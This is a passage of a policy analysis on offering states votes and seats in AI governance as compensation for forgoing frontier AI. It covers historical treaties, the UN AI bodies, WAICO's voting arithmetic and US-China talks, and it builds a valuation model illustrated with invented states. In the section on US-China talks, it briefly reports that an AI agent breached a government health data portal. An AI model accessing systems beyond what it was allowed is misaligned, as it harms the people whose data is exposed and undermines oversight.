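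| Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA | Nuclear weapons | More elected Board seats, open to non-members of the treaty | Peaceful nuclear technology | Mainly security, partly technology | Since 1970 |
| Intelsat | Some freedom to build rival networks | Votes in proportion to shares | Satellite service | Mainly the service | Limits weakened in the 1980s |
| Ozone fund | Cheap ozone-damaging chemicals | Half the committee's seats and a group veto | Payment of extra costs | Money and trade pressure, with help from the committee | Since 1990 |
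| Law of the sea, after 1994 | For developing countries, compulsory technology transfer | Council seats, with vetoes for groups of states | Some economic assistance | Rich countries' willingness to join | Over 30 years, without the United States |
| IMF's African chair | Nothing | A third chair, no extra votes | None | No sacrifice to explain | Since 2024 |

The six cases in the table are a small, non-random sample. Historians write about bargains that governments made, especially those that lasted. If a government privately turned down a seat, its refusal would leave little trace, so the table probably makes offers that include a seat look more successful than they are. India's refusal of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a well-known failure, but it isn't an example of a government turning down such an offer, because nobody offered India an equal seat.

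Several things also changed at once in each case. To isolate the effect of voice, a researcher would want to compare two similar countries that received the same goods but different votes, and none of these bargains allows anything close to that comparison. Even the ozone treaty, on which India and China changed their minds within two years, combined money, committee seats and trade restrictions.

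The cases give some support to offering states a say along with material benefits. Developing countries on the ozone committee could see whether their votes affected the funding, and West Germany could take part in planning for weapons already on its soil. Members of a more distant body would find it harder to tell whether anyone was listening. The 1922 naval treaty also fits, since Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for both rank and a freeze on American bases.

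West Germany remains the best example of a state accepting a say in decisions instead of hardware, but few states offered compensation for forgoing frontier AI would be in its position. It depended on the United States for its defence and had already given up making nuclear weapons. Canada and Japan also rely on American protection, so the example may be somewhat relevant to them. It is much less relevant to India, which has no such guarantee.

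## The offers of voice in AI governance as they stand in 2026

By late 2026, a government that wanted a say in AI governance could take part in the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the United Nations or apply to join the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai. The United States and China had also agreed to hold talks with each other.

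| Body | What members can decide | Who decides | Goods that come with it | Restraint required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | What its assessments of AI conclude | 40 experts | Shared knowledge | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nothing binding | Governments, by seeking consensus | Shared knowledge | No |
| WAICO | Its own budget, programmes and common guidelines | Members, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Chinese training and technical cooperation | No |
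| US-China dialogue | How the two warn each other of AI incidents | The two governments | None | No |

### What the UN offers

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Dialogue together in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the panel assesses AI's risks, opportunities and impact, and the Dialogue is where governments discuss policy and seek consensus. The European Union welcomed the plan and stressed that the panel should be scientifically independent. A government should therefore not count a citizen's seat on the panel as a vote of its own.

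Neither UN body can impose rules on companies or governments. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. The Dialogue gives every UN member the same chance to speak, so taking part gives no state a higher standing than the others.

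The panel's findings could still matter. Shortly before the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, the panel warned that policymakers need evidence about AI but may not get it until it is too late to act (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). If the panel's findings led to safer models, a country with no AI industry would benefit whether or not it had helped write the findings.

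The UN also launched an AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva that month. Its 40-plus members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but nobody from the American or Chinese government. The commission can't make rules, and its task is mainly to widen access to AI. The UN modelled it on a broadband commission from 2010. After 15 years of that commission's advocacy, 2.2 billion people, a quarter of the world's population, are still offline.

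Technical standards may give delegates more influence over what companies do. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on. A Chinese state-backed academy now leads work to turn it into a testing system. Stokel-Walker points out that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe and capable. A recipient with enough engineers could probably take part in this work without promising restraint, but most low-income countries would struggle to do so, as they do in ISO.

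### How WAICO would make decisions

WAICO would give its members a formal vote. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July. By 9 November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

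Most WAICO members are developing countries. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the first 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The list includes Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia, but not India or the United Arab Emirates. India and the UAE have some of the strongest ambitions in AI, so an offer of restraint from them would be worth more than one from most WAICO members.

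A Council makes WAICO's decisions and first tries to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend for the meeting to be valid. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision if WAICO had its original 29 members, and that one vote would be enough if it had only three.

Both figures are one too low if every member at the meeting votes. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.3, so at least 20 members must attend. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so the proposal needs 14 votes.

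| WAICO members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all attend | Votes that can block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Abstentions could lower these numbers, because international organisations usually treat a member that abstains as not voting. If one of the 20 members at the meeting abstained, 13 of the other 19 could pass a proposal, and if one of three members abstained, a single vote could pass it. Magliveras's figures would then be correct.

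Under these rules China has one vote and no veto. If all 38 members voted, it would need 12 others to block a decision. WAICO's formal rules are therefore much more equal than those of the IMF, where the United States can block the biggest decisions alone. But China proposed WAICO, hosts its headquarters and acts as depositary for the agreement. Stone's research on the IMF suggests that a powerful member with such advantages can often get its way without a vote.

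The Council's limited powers are probably a bigger drawback for a recipient. WAICO's functions include building members' AI skills, aligning their strategies and technical standards, and promoting cooperation on research, all in the civilian field. Magliveras thinks it might adopt binding principles, but nothing in the rules he describes would let members stop a Chinese company from training or releasing a model. Losing many of the votes that WAICO is likely to hold would therefore do China little harm.

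### Ratification and contributions

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government accepted it later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China.

Those are only two of the three required ratifications. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two. WAICO could legally begin work on that date only if a third state had ratified.

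The low threshold would let WAICO start early, with a Council very different from the one its signatories may expect. If China, Russia and one other state were the only members, China and Russia could outvote the third. The Council also has to adopt financial regulations and will presumably write its own rules of procedure. If a signatory took two years to ratify, a few early members might already have decided how much it would pay and how meetings would run.

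WAICO's members will pay annual contributions based on the budget classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. There are ten classes and an additional one for the least developed members. WAICO's Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay, so poor members will probably pay little. The organisation can also earn money from projects and, with the Council's approval, accept contributions from companies, individuals and other organisations. A member can leave with at least a year's notice, but has to settle what it owes.

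A state that joined WAICO would therefore pay for its vote, even if only a little. It would benefit overall only if it gained more from cooperation or influence than it spent on contributions and staff.

### What China offers alongside the vote

At WAICO's launch, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries AI training and seminars. He also announced cooperation centres with other regions and an AI-powered weather warning system, according to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak institute. One of the experts, Veronika Blablová, thinks WAICO's appeal lies more in the AI capabilities it could offer members than in its work on rules.

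She also suspects it mostly groups together projects that China already runs with individual countries. If so, membership would bring few new goods. Xi also addressed his promises to developing countries in general, so some non-members may receive the same help.

The same is true of Chinese AI models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who contributed to the collection, describes a Chinese strategy of making open-weight models the world's default choice. Governments can use these models without a vote in WAICO. WAICO also plans to match countries that need AI products with suppliers. This could help a small country find a good system cheaply, but it could also help Chinese companies find customers, as the American AI export programme is meant to do for American companies.

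China doesn't ask WAICO's members to forgo frontier AI. Blablová expects China to gain more partners, a regular group of supporters at the UN, and easier access to foreign markets. Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, worries that members will carry China's approach to AI governance into more influential organisations. He argues that this approach means accepting state control of information in practice. If they are right, China wants political support from WAICO's members, as the United States did when it gave more aid to members of the Security Council.

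The members' votes could still affect Chinese models if WAICO took testing seriously. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. A country that relied on Chinese models in its hospitals would have a strong interest in finding such flaws. WAICO could encourage better testing, but SESEC considers it an open question whether the organisation will represent a range of views or lead members to adopt Chinese standards.

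### The American position and the talks with China

The United States has offered other countries chips and packages of American AI, but has made no comparable offer of a vote. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that warnings about AI were overblown, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). He has also called AI risks a "hoax". A government with that view has little reason on safety grounds to compensate other countries for forgoing frontier AI, but it might do so to protect the lead of American companies.

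Recipients would also have reason to doubt a promise from the United States, which ordered its own withdrawal from 66 international bodies in January. Blablová calls American AI policy "confusing and rapidly changing" and gives export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models as an example. She thinks China may look like the more predictable partner.

Trump has been more willing to discuss AI risks with China. After he met Xi in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both statements, which otherwise nearly match. The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, to hold the next exchange in or by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

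In a speech in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this work had begun, though he described plans more than results. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that even an incident channel would first require the United States and China to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. The experts VOA interviewed expected incident warnings at most, not a comprehensive agreement on how to govern AI.

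Other countries have no part in these talks, although AI incidents can affect them. According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A channel between Washington and Beijing would give Australia no right to a warning and no say in how either government responded.

Neither leading state has promised in these talks to stop or limit its frontier programmes. Talks on testing could eventually help each check the other's restraint, which is probably what each would value most. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

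### A treaty with two states on its council

The draft treaty of November 2025 against premature superintelligence does require restraint, because it bans developing superintelligence. The ban would also bind the United States and China if they joined. Researchers wrote the draft, so it isn't an offer from any government.

The treaty's Executive Council would begin with the United States and China as its only members, so other countries would at first accept the ban without a seat. The practical case for this is that the ban would achieve little without those two, and two members can meet at short notice if inspectors find a secret training run. But the two could deadlock, and the other parties would have no vote to break the tie.

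A recipient might accept less voice under this treaty than under one that let the leading states keep working toward superintelligence. If nobody builds superintelligence, a country that forgoes it is less likely to become weak or dependent, so it has less to be compensated for. The treaty would also avoid part of the inequality that India rejected in 1968, since the same ban would apply to every party, but two countries would still start with a special role in running the agreement. India might find that easier to accept than a permanent nuclear club, but only if other countries could join the council on reasonable terms. It would also want to know whether the council could relax the ban without India's consent.

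### What recipients ask for

At the Geneva summit in July, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, what the UN could do to make developing countries' influence on AI governance genuine and not just "performative". According to Stokel-Walker, she replied that the UN is the sum of its 193 member states and that agreement among them is "almost impossible". Her frank answer would do little to reassure a government that suspected its seat was only symbolic.

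Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the General Assembly debate in September, counted 128 delegations that raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. Several asked to take part in making the rules, and some also worried about access and dependence.

| Who | On voice | On goods |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China, a UN coalition of developing countries (August 2025) | Meaningful participation in AI processes | Strong capacity-building |
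| Democratic Republic of the Congo | A part in shaping standards | Developing countries should be more than users of foreign technology |
| Belize | Concern about rules "designed elsewhere" | Concern about dependence on foreign technology |
| Botswana | A meaningful voice in standards and safeguards | Developing countries already supply minerals and energy for AI |
| Kazakhstan, on joining WAICO | A part in the organisation as a founding state | Shared expertise and a smaller technology gap |

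The Group of 77 asked most clearly for both seats and material benefits. Its spokesman said the group had been flexible in the talks on the UN panel and Dialogue, but that nobody should mistake this for giving up on either. This suggests that developing countries would resist an offer of seats without training or technology, but it doesn't show which they would choose if they had to.

Kazakhstan's stated reasons for joining WAICO lean toward material benefits. The Kazakh news site Zakon.kz reported that the government wanted access to good practice, stronger AI capabilities and a narrower technology gap. The agreement also covers common approaches to governance, but Kazakhstan didn't list votes among its reasons.

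UN speeches are weak evidence of what a government would accept. A minister gives up nothing by asking for a greater voice, and the press article on the September debate was about countries demanding one, so it quotes governments that did. Many of the other delegations may have cared more about electricity or internet access. The same article cites the World Bank's view that AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly close gaps in power, connectivity and skills. A vote can help direct money toward those gaps, but closing them also takes more than a vote.

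The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Belize and Botswana all asked for more say, yet none is among the 37 WAICO members that SESEC lists. Signing WAICO's agreement takes more effort than making a speech, and the three states may not have decided yet. They may also have doubted that a vote in WAICO would give them the influence they wanted. Belize also has long-standing diplomatic ties with Taiwan, which would make it awkward to join an organisation based in Shanghai.

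At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that every nation "needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Congolese minister similarly said that developing countries should not just receive standards they had little part in shaping. Both treated voice as something countries are owed, which would make a seat a poor substitute for material benefits.

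### Why none of these is payment for restraint

No existing body offers states a voice in return for forgoing frontier AI. WAICO gives all its members a vote and does not require restraint from them. Under the draft treaty, parties would have to accept restraint, but most would not get a seat on the first council. China may see little reason to ask WAICO's members for restraint, because few of them could build a frontier model soon.

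The 38 signatures show that governments will accept a vote when it requires little of them and may come with technical help, but not how much they would give up for one. Researchers could learn more from a country that chose only the vote or only WAICO's training, but WAICO offers the two together.

Giving states seats without asking for anything in return makes it harder to use similar seats as compensation later, as with the IMF's extra African chair. Malaysia, for example, has signed WAICO's agreement and can take part in the UN Dialogue without restricting its data centres. It would have little reason to stop hosting frontier training in return for a third seat of the same kind. A leading state would have to offer influence over something it now decides alone, such as how it tests its own companies' models before release. Bessent expects Washington to discuss that kind of testing with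 Beijing, which already has its own frontier programmes.

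## How to put together an offer and judge whether it would be accepted

A leading state that was ready to share control over the testing of its own companies' models would still need to know which governments would accept that alone, and how much it would have to add for the others. A rough calculation can help. A recipient should accept an offer when

M + qV ≥ C, where V = v / (r + h)

To secure the deal, the material benefits must have a present value, M, of at least C − qV. Here C is the cost of restraint as a lump sum, V is the present value of a real voice worth v a year, and q is the credibility of that voice. V depends on the discount rate, r, and the yearly risk of losing the voice, h.

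### Filling in the numbers

It makes sense to start with C. A yearly loss has to be converted to a lump sum, using the same discount rate used to value the voice. At 5%, losing $4 million a year forever is equivalent to losing $80 million now.

C also depends on what a government believes about AI. Finke assumes that states willing to negotiate would consider AI as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s, and would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for a long time. The expected growth raises C, but the danger lowers it only for a state whose refusal would make the agreement fail, since any other state gets the extra safety without signing.

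It's easy to count the same gain twice when estimating v. A state must usually choose between selling a vote and using it, so v should include only the larger gain. If the leading state's aid is already in M, it shouldn't appear again as income from the vote. Access to a shared computing pool also belongs in M, even if the recipient has a vote on the pool's rules.

Pessimism can also be counted twice, so a recipient that trusts the current president but fears the next one should raise h and leave q unchanged.

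### Three invented states

The table applies the calculation to three invented states, with r at 5%. The builder has companies a few months behind the frontier. The supplier makes a part that every advanced chip needs, and would lose some orders if others built fewer data centres. The non-builder is a low-income country that would mainly have to pay for inspectors and customs checks.

| State (all figures illustrative) | C | v | Goods needed with an ordinary seat (q = 50%, h = 10%) | With a strong seat (q = 90%, h = 5%) | With a weak seat (q = 25%, h = 25%) |
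|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | $300 billion | $3 billion | $290 billion | $273 billion | $297.5 billion |
| Supplier | $18 billion | $1.5 billion | $13 billion | $4.5 billion | $16.75 billion |
| Non-builder | $80 million | $30 million | None | None | $55 million |

The non-builder would accept an ordinary seat alone, because the seat is worth $100 million to it after discounting. But it would refuse if q fell below 40%, or if h rose above about 14%. The $30 million a year is close to what members of the UN Security Council have gained in an average year, and in quiet years they have gained nothing.

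Credibility and durability matter most for the supplier. Replacing a weak seat with a strong one would save the leading state more than $12 billion in goods. Even with q at 90%, the supplier would accept voice alone only if h were no more than 2.5%, which is a lot to ask of any government's promise. The supplier could also ask for more than C in return for helping with enforcement.

However, a supplier might get a seat without promising restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a council that would start with the United States and China, and that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may later join. A supplier that can expect a seat because of its factories has no reason to accept that seat as compensation for restraint.

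A seat worth $3 billion a year would not satisfy the builder on its own. Even if the seat were certain to be real and permanent, it would be worth $60 billion, leaving $240 billion to be covered by goods. Restraint by the leading state would reduce the goods needed by much more. If verified limits on both sides cut the builder's C from $300 billion to $100 billion, the goods needed with an ordinary seat would fall by $200 billion, 20 times what the seat saves.

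The length of the agreement also matters. The table assumes permanent restraint, so the recipient keeps losing money after its seat has become worthless. The supplier's $18 billion equals a loss of $0.9 billion a year. Over five years, the loss would be $3.9 billion and an ordinary seat would be worth $2.7 billion. The leading state would then need to cover only 31% of C with goods, compared with 72% under a permanent agreement.

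Real estimates of v could easily be wrong by a factor of five, so it may be more useful to calculate how large v would have to be. Even with no risk, the builder's voice would have to be worth at least $15 billion a year to replace all the goods. A finance ministry may be unable to say whether a seat is worth $1 billion or $3 billion a year, but it can probably say whether $15 billion is absurd.

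### Votes that protect the goods

A vote on how a computing pool allocates its time also makes that time harder to withdraw. The calculation so far leaves this out because it adds the value of seats and votes to the value of material benefits as if neither affected the other.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the leading state offers the supplier computing time worth $2 billion a year, with a 25% yearly risk of being cut off. The offer's present value is $6.7 billion. If recipients could jointly block expulsions, much as developing countries can block decisions on the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, the risk might fall to 10%, which would raise the present value to $13.3 billion.

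The supplier needs $18 billion in total. Without a vote on allocation, even a seat certain to be real would bring the offer to only $16.7 billion. With such a vote, the supplier would accept if q were at least 68%. At the 50% in the table it would still refuse, because a sham vote wouldn't protect the computing time either, which is why credibility matters more when the vote also has to protect the goods.

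*The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) gives some evidence that control over allocation affects who gets the money. It uses data on more than 60 international organisations since 1920 and measures how closely developing countries were aligned with the G7, mainly by counting cooperation agreements. Countries' votes in the IMF and World Bank depend largely on their financial contributions. About 67% of IMF lending went to closely aligned countries, which have only 6% of the developing world's population. For the World Bank's main lending arm, closely aligned countries received about 70% of lending but have 52% of the population.

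At the UN, where money buys less formal power, only about 20% of funds went to countries closely aligned with the permanent members of the Security Council. The difference may have other causes, since the UN spends heavily on emergencies in very poor countries, while the IMF lends to governments in financial trouble. Druschke and Nievas caution against reading their results as strictly causal. Still, a recipient would be wise to bargain over the allocation rules as well as the size of the pool.

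Leading states may resist giving up control over decisions about access and benefits. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield lists sharing these decisions as one of the main disadvantages for Washington of bringing allies into a joint AI project. He also notes that such a project would have to tell its members when a frontier training run was due, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. Members could then notice early if someone was diverting their computing time.

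### When payment spoils recognition

Offering goods alongside a seat can also make the seat less valuable. A government that wants recognition as a leading power may not feel recognised if it is also offered payment. In the calculation, raising M would then lower v.

This problem would often be manageable. If status accounted for $0.3 billion of the supplier's $1.5 billion a year and a payment destroyed all of it, the supplier would need $14 billion in goods instead of $13 billion. The greater danger is that a government may see the right to build frontier AI as a matter of national dignity, and more money could then make it less willing to sign.

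*Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with Israelis and Palestinians in which offers of material benefits increased violent opposition to compromise over issues that participants considered sacred. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic compromise over something it held sacred. *Reframing Sacred Values* explains that people take the material offer as an insult.

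People can also feel this way about a technology. In an online experiment around 2010, 14% of 1,418 Iranians said their country should never give up nuclear energy, no matter how great the benefits. These people approved less of a deal to give it up when the deal included $40 billion in aid or a threat of sanctions. The drop was barely statistically significant, and a similar experiment about nuclear weapons found no such effect. A government might therefore accept payment for not building AI weapons but take offence at an offer for its whole frontier programme.

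Offering money has had mixed results on less emotional issues. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017) reports a large randomised experiment in Germany. Offering compensation to the community did not change people's acceptance of new lines, and offering it to them personally made them less willing to accept the lines. The offer of payment may have weakened their wish to support renewable energy, or made them suspect that the lines were more harmful than they had thought.

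That suspicion could be a problem for a leading state. A government that had never thought much about frontier AI might conclude from a very generous offer that the technology was worth more than it had assumed, and raise its estimate of C.

But payment can also work as intended. *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) found that people became less supportive of nuclear power if the waste might be stored near them, and that economic incentives reduced this reaction. *Fair siting procedures* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1996) found that people's willingness to live near an unwanted facility depended largely on its expected economic effects and risks, though rules they considered fair also helped. All of these experiments and surveys concern individuals. Finance ministries routinely accept conditional money from abroad, so crowding out is probably a smaller risk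 with most governments than with a public that has come to see AI as a national cause.

A leading state can reduce the risk by separating recognition from payment. It could settle the recipient's seat first and pay later under a published formula that covers the costs of compliance, as the Multilateral Fund does, so that the money looks less like a price for the country's rank. It could also make a symbolic concession of its own, such as letting foreign inspectors into American AI laboratories. That would probably mean more than an extra seat, because what helped in the experiments with Israelis and Palestinians was a compromise that was hard for the other side to make.

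### Signs that an offer is failing

Governments rarely announce that a seat has disappointed them, so the leading state would have to infer it from what they do.

| Sign | What it may mean | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Low attendance | The government thinks its vote changes nothing | It has few diplomats, owes contributions or wants to avoid taking sides |
| Junior delegates | Ministers have lost interest | The work has become technical, and an engineer is more useful than an ambassador |
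| Membership of a rival body | The government wants influence it lacks here | It wants the rival's loans or training as well |
| New demands for money | The seat has proved less valuable than expected | Compliance has become more expensive |
| Delayed ratification | The government regrets signing or hopes for better terms | The legislature is slow |
| Continued investment in domestic frontier projects | The state is preparing to cheat or leave | It is insuring itself against losing its seat, or the work is within the rules |

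Attendance is easy to measure but hard to interpret because states miss votes for different reasons. UN members can lose their vote in the General Assembly if they fail to pay their dues in full for two years. *With a little help from my friends?* (Hug 2023) cites research that attributes a large share of absences to this. Other absences are probably deliberate. When the Assembly voted on Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2023, 13 of its 193 members neither voted nor abstained. Small countries can miss such votes to avoid offending either the United States or Russia, and might do the same in an AI body when the United States and China disagree.

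The creation of a rival body is a stronger sign that states care about votes when members of the existing body have complained about their share. Boston University's *Who Controls Multilateral Development Finance?* notes that scholars partly attribute the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the New Development Bank to their core members' perceived lack of voice in existing banks. The New Development Bank's five founders had about 13% of the votes in the World Bank and 22% of the world economy. However, they kept their World Bank seats, and the new banks gave them another source of loans.

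Slow ratification often has little to do with the agreement itself. UNCTAD's *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification* summarises a study by Haftel and Thompson of more than 2,500 investment treaties, which found that only half of signed treaties had been ratified by both countries within two years. Ratification took longer where the rules for legislative approval were stricter or where more people could block the government. A two-year delay would therefore be weak evidence of regret in a country with a divided parliament, but more worrying in one whose leader controls parliament.

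Continued investment in training hardware is probably the best evidence that a government plans to train frontier models, because it presumably wouldn't spend billions on hardware it didn't expect to use. But a data centre for running finished models can look similar from outside to one for training them, so inspectors would need to check how the operators use the chips.

It helps to compare whom a government sends to the AI body with whom it sends to other international bodies. Sending junior staff to the AI body means little if the country sends junior staff everywhere, but if it sends its ambassador to the nuclear agency, it probably values the AI seat less. A sudden change in participation just after the country loses an important vote would also be more informative than low participation from the start.

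### Voice as something people are owed

The calculation treats seats and votes as compensation, but many people would say that anyone whose job, public services or safety depends on frontier AI should have a say in it, regardless of what AI their government could build. National democracies work roughly this way. Druschke and Nievas point out that citizens pay taxes according to their means but have equal votes. At the IMF, by contrast, 1% of the votes costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much, relative to GDP, as it costs the richest fifth. A citizen of a rich country has about 14 times as much voting power there as a citizen of a poorer one.

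An agreement to forgo frontier AI would probably produce similar inequality. The hypothetical non-builder accepts a modest offer because it has little to give up, but an AI-assisted pandemic could kill as large a share of its population as of the builder's. C measures how much a government would have to sacrifice, which can differ greatly from how much its people have at stake. If a leading state offered each country just enough to get it to sign, the countries that could cause it the most trouble would get the most influence.

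The argument that states are entitled to a voice also has problems. Seats go to governments, and some governments would use them against the people they claim to represent. Giving each state one vote would give Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people the same vote as India's 1.4 billion. Being affected by a decision also doesn't determine how much say someone should have. A country might reasonably expect to be told about an AI incident that threatened its hospitals, but not to have a veto over every American model.

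*International Agreements on AI Safety* acknowledges that sharing AI's benefits matters for reasons other than persuading states to sign. The same could be true of giving states a say in decisions. Leading states could give every country some basic rights, such as warnings of serious incidents and a chance to comment on testing rules, whether or not it forgoes frontier AI. They could then offer additional votes or vetoes as compensation to those that do.

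This would leave leading states with fewer seats and votes that they could easily give up in a bargain. A recipient can apply the same distinction to any offer by asking whether it would keep the seat if it refused to forgo frontier AI. If so, the seat should count as zero in qV, however useful the seat may be.
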